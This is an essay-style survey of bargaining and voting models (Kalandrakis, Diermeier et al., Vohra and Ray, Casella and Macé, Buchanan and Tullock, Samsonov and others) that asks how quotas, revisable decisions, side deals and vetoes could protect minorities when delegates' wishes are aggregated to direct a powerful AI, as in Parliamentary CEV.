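Kalandrakis studied the simplest version of this in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), and published the three-player analysis as *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004). Three delegates divide a new surplus of 100 in every period, forever. Each period, a randomly chosen delegate proposes a division, which needs two votes to pass. If it fails, the delegates repeat the previous period's division.

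Suppose the last division was 70, 30, 0. If the first delegate is randomly picked to propose, it proposes to keep all 100, and the third delegate votes yes because it loses nothing now and gains later. Once one delegate holds everything, the other two have nothing to lose, so whoever proposes next can find a partner who will accept nothing, and take all 100. The second delegate would also propose to keep everything if picked. If the third is picked, it leaves the second with 30 and takes the other 70. Each period therefore has a two-thirds chance of reaching a division that gives one delegate everything, and from then on every proposer takes all 100. Kalandrakis shows that reaching that point takes at most 2.5 periods on average, whatever the starting division and however patient the delegates are.

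Each delegate still averages a third of the surplus over the long run, but in any one period two of the three get nothing. In a single bargain among three under the earlier model, the proposer would take two thirds, one partner would get the remaining third, and the other delegate would get nothing.

Other equilibria of such games are more moderate. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) recounts that Epple and Riordan in 1987, and Richter in 2014, constructed equilibria with an equal division. Richter's delegates waste part of the surplus whenever they inherit certain unequal divisions, which deters anyone from creating one. But once an unequal division exists, everyone would gain by agreeing not to waste anything, which weakens the deterrent. Pei avoids this problem in a different game, where two players can commit to a demand by accepting a loss, and incompatible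 demands destroy that period's surplus. If the players are patient and the loss is small, an equilibrium exists in which they split the surplus equally in almost every period and never have much to gain from renegotiating. But a two-player game has no majority that could combine against a third player, so the result does little to show that an outvoted minority would be protected.

### Defending a neighbour's property

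In Kalandrakis's model, delegates let each other lose everything because each expects a turn as proposer. If the same party always makes the proposals, the others have more reason to protect each other. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) studies this in a model where a majority or supermajority can repeatedly reallocate a finite number of units, and some players hold vetoes. Property can be safe in this model because its owner has the formal power to block redistribution, or because players without that power defend each other's holdings, each expecting to be the next victim.

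Delegates B, C and D, with 40, 30 and 20 units, show how the second mechanism works. Suppose the agenda setter is still permanent, and in effect holds a veto because nothing passes unless it proposes it, but there is no deadline. The talks end only when the agenda setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. It would like to take B's 40 and leave the rest alone, as it did in round 1, but C now votes no. If that proposal passed, the agenda setter could next take C's 30, give B 20 and leave D at 20, and B and D would accept. To win C's vote, the agenda setter has to leave C secure, which it can do by raising D to 30. If anyone then proposes to strip C, D votes no because it would be left alone against two delegates with nothing to lose. C would do the same for D. The talks end with 40 for the agenda setter, 0 for B, and 30 each for C and D.

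So the protection is real but partial, since B still loses everything. It also breaks easily.

A deadline removes this protection. Suppose that, with C and D at 30 each, the delegates learn that only two rounds remain. In the last round, D would have no later rounds to worry about, so it would let the agenda setter take C's units. When the delegates reason backwards from that round, C and D both lose everything.

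Raising the quota can also remove this protection. Suppose B, C and D hold 10 units each, a fourth delegate, E, holds nothing, and a plan needs two of their four votes to pass. Blocking a plan then takes three no votes. If B, C or D lost its units, the other two could no longer defend themselves, so all three vote against any plan to take units from one of them. If the quota rises to three, two no votes are enough to block a plan, and B and C can protect each other without D. The agenda setter then proposes to take D's 10 units, and B, C and E vote for it. Giving B a veto under the original quota is even worse for C and D, because B no longer needs them and the agenda setter can take the units of both with the votes of B and E. Diermeier and colleagues conclude more generally that adding veto players or raising the supermajority requirement may reduce the protection of property.

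For minorities, the most important way this mutual defense can fail is that delegates know who will be targeted next. D defends C because the agenda setter wants units and doesn't care whose they are, so D could be next. If the proposer wanted only to punish heretics, delegates for everyone else could allow it without endangering themselves, provided they still had the votes to defend one another afterwards, as a solid majority always does.

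### How a group gives its authority to one member

*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) describes how a group might itself create a permanent agenda setter by voting. The group, which could be a set of trade unions facing one employer, makes repeated offers to an outside party. Its members value an agreement differently, and none of them knows how low an offer the outsider would accept. Before each offer, they can vote to change their own decision rule.

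If a group has one offer left to make to an outsider whose minimum is equally likely to be 2 or 4, an offer of 4 is certain to succeed and an offer of 2 succeeds half the time. A member who values agreement at 8 gains 4 from the safe offer and 3 on average from the gamble, so it prefers to offer 4. A member who values agreement at 5 gains 1 from the safe offer and 1.5 on average from the gamble, so it prefers to offer 2. If they knew the outsider's minimum, both would want to offer exactly that. A low early offer helps to reveal the minimum and so reduces later disagreements among members. Members who fear being outvoted later therefore favour tougher offers now than they would if negotiating alone.

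Members who badly want a deal dislike that risk, and they can avoid it by giving up power. This happens under three conditions:

- Some members, too few to decide alone, want an offer that is certain to succeed.
- One further member would rather make a tougher offer under the current rule, but would support the generous one if it controlled every future decision.
- That member and the first group together have enough votes to change the rule.

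They then hand control to the further member and get their generous offer. Anesi and Buisseret show that such trades continue until one member holds all the negotiating authority. In their model, that member can't expropriate the others because it decides only what to offer the outsider. If its authority also covered how the group divides its own gains, the group would have voted to create the kind of agenda setter that took everything from B, C and D.

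### One final decision or many revisable ones

In Cederborg's version of Parliamentary CEV, the delegates would vote once and the result would be final. A vote on which successor AI to build would also be final if the delegates had no say over that AI afterwards. The alternative is an AI that carries out a modest plan and then lets the delegates revise it.

On balance, revisable decisions protect minorities better than final ones, but only if nobody can foresee which revision will be the last and no plan does permanent harm. The table shows the outcomes for the permanent agenda setter and the three delegates when the quota is two.

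| Procedure | Agenda setter | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holdings at the start | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| One final vote | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Two rounds, known in advance | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Three or more rounds, known in advance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No foreseeable end | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The middle rows support holding a single vote, which strips only the delegate whose consent the plan doesn't need, whereas a short series of votes strips every delegate. Ali and colleagues prove that when the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, an agenda setter always does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with an open-ended process.

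Kalandrakis's model is a harder test for revisable decisions because the talks never end, yet the proposer eventually takes everything in each period and the other two delegates get nothing. Unlike a delegate excluded from a single three-way bargain, who gets nothing permanently, these two have another chance in the next period. Once proposers are taking everything, the chance that a given delegate gets nothing for 30 periods in a row is (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. Later chances help a great deal if people can survive a bad period. But if a plan may kill people or take away their delegates, the first round can be as final for them as a single vote.

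Both arrangements also fail to protect a minority against a solid majority. The majority can vote the same way every time, so the minority gains nothing from the right to reopen a decision, and any concession the minority wins can be reopened too.

Protection for minorities also depends on whether decisions can be revised later. The current majority could propose a successor AI that ignores all future votes. If the rules permit such a plan, the delegates face a final decision whenever someone proposes it, and the fear of being the next target no longer deters them from harming a minority. The designer would have to forbid plans that end the process. But that would also block some good plans that can't be undone, and people who can't rely on an agreement lasting will invest less in it.

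### Proposal rights and time limits as safeguards

Choosing the proposer at random doesn't limit what that proposer can do. If there is a deadline and each winning plan becomes the next fallback, the last proposer has the advantage. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which proposers change and the last one is effectively a dictator, so a random draw would only decide who that is. A minority also gains almost nothing from its turn to propose against a solid majority, because the majority can vote no and wait until one of its own members proposes.

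Rotation's predictability is another drawback. Ali, Bernheim and Fan found in 2019 that when the first plan to pass is final, even a modest ability to foresee who will have bargaining power next can give the first proposer the entire surplus. Alice's advantage over Bob and Carol in the three-round experiment came from such a known order. If proposal rights move between parties, the draw should happen immediately before each proposal.

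Amendment rights help only if they belong to someone other than the agenda setter. Ali and colleagues find that open and closed rules lead to the same outcome in their model, because one delegate writes every proposal under both rules. Even amendments by other delegates may help only the majority, as in Britz and Gersbach's model.

A different rule would make the agenda setter publish its whole sequence of proposals in advance and follow it regardless of which plans pass. Shepsle and Weingast analysed such fixed agendas in 1984. If voters look ahead and each winning plan then faces the next proposal, the agenda setter can reach only outcomes at most two majority-approved steps from the starting point. In the example, any two majorities of two share at least one member, who approves both steps and so can't lose by them. The agenda setter gives up least if that member is D, and so stops at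 80. The rule saves D's 20 units and does nothing for B or C. It protects no one if the talks end when the first plan passes, because a fixed agenda can then reach anything that some chain of majority votes could reach. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* similarly argues that the agendas allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice in real legislatures give more influence than the standard models suggest, even over strategic voters.

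Delegates other than the agenda setter do better with a limit of one round than with a limit of three, and better still with no limit. Talks have to stop at some point, though, and one way to avoid a foreseeable last round is to end them at random, with a small probability after each vote. Ali and colleagues suggest reading the open-ended model this way. The stopping point has to stay unknown until the end, because in division problems three rounds' notice is enough for the agenda setter to take everything under any quota up to two-thirds. The agenda setter would also have a motive to invent a deadline, for example by manufacturing a crisis. If software delegates could complete a round in a millisecond, three milliseconds' notice would be enough.

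## Which coalitions form, and what they do to outsiders

Fear of being the next victim can lead delegates to defend one another, but it doesn't restrain a solid majority. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that such a majority could do terrible harm even if it only weakly wanted to.

### A narrow majority with a mild taste for harm

The argument uses the Condorcet criterion, which requires a voting rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose a powerful AI applies a rule that meets this criterion to the idealised wishes of billions of people. Suppose also that 51% of them agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasing, all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The 51% then share a favourite plan that includes this harm. It gets 51% of the vote against any alternative,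 so the AI carries it out. Allowing lotteries between plans doesn't change the result, because the 51% prefer the certainty of their favourite plan to any gamble. The dread of the 49% doesn't change it either, because a head-to-head vote doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels.

The conclusion follows directly from the definition, so rejecting it means rejecting one of three premises. The first is that the rules allow any outcome, however cruel. The second is that the majority loses nothing by harming the minority. In ordinary politics it usually loses a great deal, and Cederborg points out that a narrow majority that barely cares about persecution won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. The third is that the bloc exists, which would require more than four billion people with identical wishes.

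Taken literally, that is hard to believe. Cederborg suggests it may become less far-fetched after idealisation, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. The argument also works if the 51% agree only on which plan is best. But even that agreement may be hard to reach, because a plan for the whole future settles who gets what, and most people would like a slightly larger share for themselves.

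Once members of the majority disagree about something, the minority can trade its votes. Suppose five delegates face two decisions. A, B and C would each gain 1 if the AI hurt D and E, who would each lose 100. A also wants a park. A would gain 5 from it, but B and C would lose 2 each, and D and E would lose 1 each.

| Outcome | A | B | C | D | E | What a majority would rather have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
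| Harm, no park | 1 | 1 | 1 | −100 | −100 | No harm, park (A, D, E) |
| No harm, park | 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Harm, park (A, B, C) |
| Harm, park | 6 | −1 | −1 | −101 | −101 | Harm, no park (B, C, D, E) |
| No harm, no park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harm, no park (A, B, C) |

If the delegates vote on each issue separately, the harm passes and the park fails. D and E can then offer to vote for the park if A votes against the harm, which would leave all three better off. But B and C can make A a better offer by agreeing to the park and keeping the harm. With vote trading, the majority is no longer certain to win, but D and E are still not safe.

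*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) explains a general result behind this example. If how much people care about one decision doesn't depend on how the others turn out, the only plan that could beat every other plan is the one that follows the majority on each issue. Here that plan is "harm, no park", and it loses to the bargain between A, D and E. No plan beats all the others, so the Condorcet criterion doesn't determine what the AI should do. The criterion requires the AI to hurt the minority only when the majority has no internal disagreement that a trade could exploit. Such a majority is much rarer than one whose members happen to dislike the same people.

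### Why majority coalitions are unstable

In game theory, an outcome is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting on its own. In the park example, a majority can impose any of the four outcomes, and for each outcome there is a majority whose members all prefer a different one, so the core is empty.

Dividing a surplus by majority vote leads to the same problem. When three delegates share 1 unit, any two can take all of it, so a division is in the core only if every pair already has at least 1 between them. Adding up the three pairs counts each delegate twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so no division is in the core.

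When the core is empty, outsiders have some hope because they can always make a counteroffer. If A and B are about to take half each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. But A can then offer B more, and so on until a final vote ends the bargaining. We can't predict from the core who will be left out at that point.

The core also takes no account of what a coalition does to people outside it. This hardly matters in many bargaining problems, such as a merger of two firms that leaves a third roughly where it was. But a coalition that controls a powerful AI could leave outsiders far worse off. Such side effects, which economists call externalities, change what an outsider will agree to. In the following example, A, B and C own 10 units each. Any two of them can seize everything the third owns, but 2 of those 10 units are lost in the process. If all three cooperate, they produce 6 more units.

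| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A and B against C | 14 | 14 | 0 | 28 |
| All three, equal shares | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

Full cooperation produces the largest total payoff, and attacking C produces the smallest. But A and B prefer the attack to an equal three-way split, because each gets 14 instead of 12.

### When everyone joins one agreement

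If A and B attack in the example, the three parties together get 8 units less than they could, so all three have a reason to look for a better agreement. Vohra and Ray (2025) study such agreements in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*. They start from the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they get from inaction, and add the threat that some of the parties will leave together. This threat affects the result only by limiting which divisions are possible.

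They also restrict which threats are credible. A coalition that breaks away has to share its proceeds by the same bargaining rule as everyone else. With equal bargaining weights, A and B would split their 28 units evenly, as would any other pair. A division therefore holds only if at least two of the three people get 14 or more. If inaction is worth 0, the rule gives two people 14 each and the third 8. If C is the third, C agrees to give up a fifth of what C owned, because C would otherwise lose everything to A and B.

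In the standard theory, C could escape by offering A 17 units to join an attack on B and keeping 11, which would leave both of them better off. Vohra and Ray's restriction rules this out because everyone knows that A and C would split their gains evenly once they had paired up. In the division game, desperate delegates had an advantage because they would accept less in return for their votes. That advantage disappears when a coalition always shares by a fixed norm, because it can't give a partner less just because the partner would accept less.

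Vohra and Ray prove that when coalitions don't affect outsiders, an agreement that includes everyone and wastes nothing can always survive, even if the core is empty. The theorem assumes that people can freely transfer utility, that their relative bargaining weights stay the same in every coalition, and that everyone together can produce at least as much as any two separate groups. In one of their examples, any pair can produce 0.8 and all three people can produce 1. The core is empty, but the three still reach an agreement, in which two get 0.4 each and one gets 0.2. The theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. If any pair can take the whole unit, as under majority rule, the same calculation gives two people 0.5 each and the third nothing, even though the third is a party to the agreement.

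With externalities, even an efficient agreement may fail, and the outcome depends on how a breakaway affects those it leaves behind. Vohra and Ray describe three countries that can each cut pollution, which benefits all three. If the countries are identical, each gets about 3.46 when all cooperate. But a country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cut pollution together. Each country therefore wants to be the one outside, and the full agreement fails.

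Their model of a research race is closer to what people fear from powerful AI. Three identical firms compete for a prize, and firms that join forces become much more productive. If the productivity gain is large enough, any two firms can overpower the third and expect more than two thirds of the prize. An agreement among all three can still hold, but only if it gives two of the firms more than the third, even though they are identical. So if coalitions can overpower outsiders, an agreement that includes everyone can still be unfair, and people may join mainly because they fear being left out.

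*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) examines how such agreements develop over time. People can sign binding agreements, merge them into larger ones and cancel them. Everyone covered by a new agreement must sign it, and the signatories share the surplus it creates relative to their situation just before. Transfers between them have no upper limit. Heitzig proves that an agreement covering everyone lasts once it has formed, however patient or impatient the parties are, while no smaller arrangement is permanent.

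It is less certain that the parties will ever get that far. Heitzig proves that they do if there are only three of them, if they are impatient enough, or if dividing the gains matters less to them than securing the gains at all. In other cases they might keep forming and dissolving smaller coalitions forever. Such a cycle can't follow a fixed schedule, but whether it could happen at random is an open question. Fast automated negotiation is the hard case, because the parties lose little by holding out for better terms.

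Permanence doesn't necessarily help C. If A, B and C sign an agreement at the outset and share its surplus equally, each gets 12. If A and B first pair up against C, C is left with nothing, and the later agreement between all three adds 8 units. Sharing those 8 equally brings A and B to about 16.7 each and C to 2.7. Any two people therefore have a reason to pair up before talking to the third. The final agreement raises C from zero but leaves C with about a quarter of the original 10 units. Under a rule that lets any signatory leave, C could cancel the final agreement, but this would only return C to zero, because C never signed the earlier agreement between A and B and so couldn't cancel it.

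A designer could prevent this by measuring gains relative to the situation before any coalition formed. Banning early agreements might also work, but delegates who expected to cooperate against C could act as if they had signed one.

### The power to retaliate

In practice, outvoted groups often do better than these models suggest, partly because they can cause disruption. *Cooperation and Retaliation in Legislative Bargaining* (Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras, 2021) quotes James Madison's warning that a minority faction may "clog the administration" and "convulse the society" even though it can't win a vote. The paper adds this power to the Baron–Ferejohn model. Some legislators increase the surplus by a fixed amount if they vote for the winning plan, others shrink it by the same amount if they vote against it, and the rest have no effect on it.

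Legislators with either kind of power join winning coalitions more often and can expect a larger share. Suppose five legislators divide a surplus of 1 by simple majority, delay barely reduces payoffs, and one legislator's support would add 0.1 to the surplus. Solving the model gives that legislator an expected payoff of about 0.29, compared with 0.19 for each of the others. When someone else is proposing, the powerful legislator has a 65% chance of being included in the coalition, compared with about 46% for an ordinary legislator who isn't proposing.

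Despite this advantage, proposers sometimes leave the powerful delegate out. If they always included it, it could demand so much for its vote that they would prefer to lose the extra 0.1. Leaving it out some of the time limits what it can demand but wastes part of the surplus. Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras find that impatient legislators include everyone who can affect the surplus, sometimes in coalitions larger than the rules require. As legislators become more patient, exclusion and waste increase. Under unanimity the advantage disappears, because a proposer has to win every vote.

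Real groups do bargain this way. When the US Congress debated limits on acid rain in 1990, Midwestern states with heavily polluting power plants delayed their support until they received enough compensation. Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras estimate that the free emission permits these states obtained were worth roughly $2 billion a year in 2019 dollars.

A powerful AI that enforces whatever the delegates decide could remove this protection. A strike achieves little if machines do the work, and an uprising is hopeless against an AI that can anticipate and contain it. The AI might also make a group's cooperation worthless by producing everything the group would have contributed. Suppose a coalition gains 3 units from hurting a minority. If the minority could make the coalition lose 4 units in return, the coalition would leave it alone. If the minority could not retaliate at all, a gain of 0.003 would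 be reason enough to hurt it. The mild taste for harm in Cederborg's argument is so dangerous because an AI could remove even the small losses that would otherwise deter the majority from acting on it.

Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras don't allow negative shares, but under rules that permit losses, a group without leverage could lose as much as the rules allow. A group may have leverage before the AI exists, such as the ability to block the AI's construction, but this helps only if the group uses it to obtain protections that the later vote can't remove.

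A designer could try to recreate the deterrent artificially, for instance by letting every group withhold part of the surplus if the others exclude it. How well that would work is conjecture. Judging by the model, patient delegates would sometimes exclude such groups anyway, and the withheld surplus would be wasted. In the model, legislators who can choose whether to acquire the power to help or retaliate all do so. Giving concessions to people who can cause damage encourages others to become dangerous, and does nothing for young children or animals, who can't threaten anybody.

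### Secret ballots and side deals

Secret ballots would make it harder for a coalition to check that its members had voted as promised. The evidence that this matters comes from experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, described by Casella and Macé, in which people voted openly on a series of issues. Some supported proposals they disliked, hoping for support in return, though proposals that came up early did better than later ones. Secrecy would weaken such exchanges among a majority, but it would equally weaken a minority's efforts to win over A with a park. It wouldn't affect a solid majority, whose members vote the same way without any promises. Whether a minority would gain on balance is conjecture.

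Secrecy also fails to stop promises that depend only on the result, since nobody needs to know who voted for what. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) studies committees whose members can make binding promises to pay one another if a proposal passes or fails. Groups of any size can coordinate, but they can't withdraw a promise unless the recipient agrees. Under these conditions, the committee always chooses the option with the larger total benefit.

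Binding side deals could protect a minority at little loss to its members. In the park example, A, B and C each lose 1 unit if the AI leaves D and E unharmed. D and E could promise them 3 units in total, perhaps 1 each, if the AI does no harm, and avoid a combined loss of 200. A ban on binding side deals would prevent this. But the protection depends on D and E owning something that the majority can't vote to take. It also fails when the majority is large enough for its mild tastes to add up. If a thousand people would each gain 1 unit from hurting D and E, their total gain of 1,000 would exceed the victims' loss of 200, and D and E couldn't offer enough to prevent the harm.

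Payments don't always go to the people who lose, either. Suppose a reform is worth 20, 8 and 1 to its three supporters and leaves its two opponents worse off by 2 and 3. The opponents could together offer the supporter who gains least up to 5 to switch sides. In one of Lazrak and Zhang's equilibria, the supporter who gains most prevents this by promising that supporter 4 if the reform passes, and the opponents get nothing.

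Selling the votes themselves is riskier. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, construct an equilibrium in which any trade ends with one voter holding a majority of the votes. In a later extension that Casella and Macé report, a known minority wins half the time in a large electorate, whether the minority is 10% or 40% of the voters. The winner is whichever side's keenest buyer gets the votes, so this result does not amount to protection for the minority. With many voters, people are on average worse off than under ordinary majority voting. When the leaders of the two groups bargain instead, the minority wins less often than it should in both theory and experiment, but people do better overall than without trade.

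A ban on such deals would be hard to enforce. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes that legislators on both sides of a vote trade want to keep it secret, so researchers have to infer trades from voting patterns. Designers could inspect messages between software delegates more easily than anyone can monitor politicians' private conversations. But delegates that reason well might reach the same understanding without exchanging any messages.

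### Bundling issues and spreading votes

Putting many issues into one plan lets delegates trade concessions without buying or selling votes, which is much of the appeal of a moral parliament. Models of vote trading give this hope only limited support. In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result, and that if any coalition may form, nobody can do better than at that result without somebody else doing worse. This gives a minority only weak protection, since "Harm, no park" also meets that condition because every alternative makes B worse off.

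Trades between pairs can even hurt everyone. Casella and Macé describe an example by Riker and Brams with three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gets a payoff of 2. The voters then make three trades, each of which helps the two who make it and hurts the third. After these trades, all six proposals fail and each voter gets 0.

The agenda setter, who designs the bundles, can exploit this. Suppose there are three voters and three proposals, and each proposal gives a different voter a gain of 3 and the other two a loss of 2 each. The proposals would fail if voted on separately or in a single bundle. But the agenda setter can cut each proposal in half and pair the halves. A bundle with half of the first proposal and half of the second gives the first two voters 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 each, so it passes. The other two pairings pass for the same reason, and every voter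 ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. This example uses Câmara and Eguia's 2017 model. They show more generally that the agenda setter's best choice of bundles never leaves a majority better off than rejecting everything.

Casella and Macé find more promise in letting people move their own votes between decisions. In the park example, each delegate could have two votes to divide between the two issues. If they all use both votes on the issue they care about most, D and E cast four votes against the harm, A casts two for the park, and B and C cast four against it. Both proposals fail, and nobody loses anything. A, B and C could still win by concentrating their votes on the harm, but B and C would have to take votes away from opposing the park, which matters more to them. If all three cared only about the harm, they would put all six votes into it and win. The method also needs separate decisions,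 which Parliamentary CEV doesn't have.

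## Voting thresholds and vetoes

Side payments and spread votes don't change the quota, so any three delegates who agree can still pass a plan in the five-delegate example. A designer could require four votes, or all five. With n delegates and a quota of q, a proposer can pass a plan without the support of n − q of them, a number that is zero only when the vote must be unanimous.

### What a higher quota changes

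In the Baron–Ferejohn model, the price of a partner's vote is d/n whatever the quota, because each delegate can expect an equal share on average if the vote fails. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, prove that this holds for every quota below unanimity even if delegates can make binding demands beforehand. A higher quota therefore doesn't make partners richer. It forces the proposer to buy more of them. With five delegates and d = 1:

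| Quota | Delegates left out | Proposer | Each partner | Each left-out delegate | Proposer, if it may take 10 from each left-out delegate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |

With five delegates, raising the quota from three votes to four reduces the number of possible victims from two to one, but doesn't protect the one who remains. With eight billion delegates, a 99% quota would still let a proposer leave out 80 million people. If a plan needs q votes from n delegates, a group that votes together can block it only if the group has more than n − q members. A tenth of humanity therefore needs a quota above 90%, and a single person needs unanimity. Under unanimity, the narrow majority in Cederborg's example, which mildly prefers cruelty, can't pass its plan if the victims would rather let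 the talks fail.

### The cost of protection

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask which quota a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. The best quota minimises the sum of two costs and is usually short of unanimity. External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on the person. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group, as in a town where every resident can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, and they fall as the quota rises, reaching zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the quota.

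Decision costs rise most steeply as the voting threshold approaches unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, describes towns where the owners of a fifth of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. Someone who wants an exception needs the consent of the other four fifths, and can do without an owner who asks too much. If the town required everyone's consent, each owner could hold out for the entire gain from the exception. Decision costs would be lowest under a dictatorship.

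Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes someone who expects to win and lose as often as everyone else. A heretic among fanatics can't expect this, and a quota that minimises the average person's costs can put all the external costs on the same people every time. *The Structure of the Models*, also from the book, acknowledges a related problem. If a minority feels more strongly than the majority, as a defendant would in a vote on their own execution, any quota short of unanimity can do more harm than good unless the winners compensate the losers.

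The calculation also changes when losses can be very large. In the earlier version of the five-delegate game in which half of whatever the proposer takes is wasted, let each left-out delegate lose up to 1,000. Before the draw, each delegate's expected payoff is then −249.75 with a quota of three, about −142.57 with a quota of four and 0.2 under unanimity. If failed talks leave everyone where they started, delay can destroy at most that 0.2. Someone who didn't know which delegate would represent them should then choose unanimity, however slow it is.

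Requiring unanimity still does harm when it blocks a useful plan. *The Rule of Unanimity* counts a failure to act together as itself an external cost. Guttman objected in 1998 that a single veto could stop a project that greatly helps a majority and slightly hurts a minority. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that such a project produces enough gain to compensate the losers, so some version of it could win everyone's consent. This assumes that the winners have something the losers want and can transfer it to them.

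### One large group and several small ones

In the cases so far, every delegate has had one vote and nobody has belonged to a lasting bloc. In *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, Merkel and Vanberg (2019) found that even under majority rule, three such people seldom tried to leave anyone out if they had earned the money together. Groups with old loyalties and very unequal sizes are a harder case.

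*Minorities in Dictatorship and Democracy* (Samsonov, 2025) models a country with one large ethnic group and several small ones. Each group votes as a bloc, and its number of votes and chance of being the proposer are proportional to its size. In the main example, the large group has 12 votes and ten small groups have one each. The table gives each small group's expected share of the surplus at the paper's discount factor of 0.6 and at 0.99, which is closer to what fast software delegates would have.

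| Quota (of 22 votes) | Who can pass a plan | Small group's share, d = 0.6 | Small group's share, d = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 10 | The large group alone, or enough small ones | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 11 or 12 | The large group, with or without others | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| 13 | The large group and one small one | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 21 | The large group and nine small ones | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 22 | Everyone together | 4.5% | 4.5% |

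A simple majority is 12 votes, which is in the worst range for the small groups. The large group can take everything whenever it proposes. A small group gets something only when it proposes, and even then it must offer the large group enough to win its vote. The large group accepts slightly less than it could expect to get by waiting, because delay makes a later share worth less. The small group keeps only that difference, which almost disappears when delay barely reduces the value of a share.

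Quotas just above the large group's size do little to help the small groups. At 21 votes, the large group needs nine of the ten small groups but can choose which nine, and the small groups cannot pass a proposal without it. With d = 0.99, the small groups expect less than a sixth of what they would get under unanimity.

The top row shows why a minority might prefer a dictator to majority rule. Samsonov treats a low quota as autocracy, where a few small groups can govern together. He cites the Syrian minorities who hesitated to join the uprising against the Assads, whose core supporters came from small religious groups. In Ivory Coast, discrimination against immigrants grew after competitive elections replaced the long rule of Félix Houphouët-Boigny. In Somalia, the dictator Siad Barre opened government jobs to the marginalised Gaboye, although his government also confiscated Bantu land for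 larger clans.

These averages don't show how often a small group gets nothing. With a quota of two, the large group proposes 55% of the time and takes everything when it does, and any particular small group gets nothing 91% of the time. Under unanimity, every small group always gets something. The model also assumes that no group's share can be negative. Without that assumption, a low quota would let almost any proposer take what almost everyone else already has. The historical evidence is also mixed. In Samsonov's data, countries with more checks on their leaders include a smaller proportion of minorities in government, as the model suggests, but they also discriminate against fewer minorities, which the model doesn't suggest.

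### Why unanimity is slow

If every vote is essential, delegates can gain by seeming hard to please. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) analyse a proposer who has two chances to win over two responders. The talks may collapse after the first refusal, and only the responders know how much they would get if that happened.

Suppose a proposer and two responders are dividing a surplus of 1, and each responder values collapse at either 0.1 or 0.4. Under unanimity, a proposer who thinks a responder's value is 0.4 has to offer that much in the final round. A responder whose value is 0.1 may therefore gain an extra 0.3 by voting no and passing for one whose value is 0.4. Under majority rule, this bluff is risky because the proposer can seek the other responder's vote instead. Piazolo and Vanberg find that proposers have to offer more for a vote under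 unanimity, and that over a wide range of cases the proposer prefers a first offer that might fail.

Unreliable partners make this worse. In Piazolo (2024), *The "German Vote" and its consequences*, one responder sometimes promises to vote yes and then votes no. This makes the other responder less willing to vote yes under either rule. Under unanimity, its yes vote may not pass the proposal and may only reveal that it would accept a small share. Under majority rule, it has less reason to fear being left out, because the proposer can't count on the unreliable partner instead.

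An AI that could inspect every delegate's preferences would make this kind of bluff pointless, but it might not end the delay. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, talks can stall even though everyone has full information. Before each round, every delegate can announce a minimum share. Each announcement becomes binding for that round with some fixed probability. A proposer is then picked at random, as usual.

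With three delegates, d = 0.9 and a one-in-two chance that a demand binds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone demands about 45%. The delegates can agree only if at most one of these demands binds, so half of all rounds fail. Nobody gains by asking for less. To fit alongside another binding demand, a delegate would have to go down to about 27%, which is what it can expect from waiting anyway. The same equilibrium becomes much worse as the group grows:

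| Delegates | Chance of agreement in a round | Expected rounds until agreement | Surplus lost to delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 5.3 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 93 | 90% |

With eight billion delegates, the chance of agreement in any round would be practically zero, and faster rounds wouldn't help. Better equilibria can exist. For example, three delegates can agree immediately if their demands bind at least 63% of the time, but that threshold rises quickly with the number of delegates.

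In this model, letting a plan pass with all but one vote removes the delay completely. Proposers leave out whoever demands the most, so the delegates undercut one another until nobody demands more than they could expect from waiting. However, the proposer can do whatever the rules allow to the delegate left out. The quota also may not prevent delay when delegates act in groups, because any two who always vote together can block a plan and so have the same reason to hold out.

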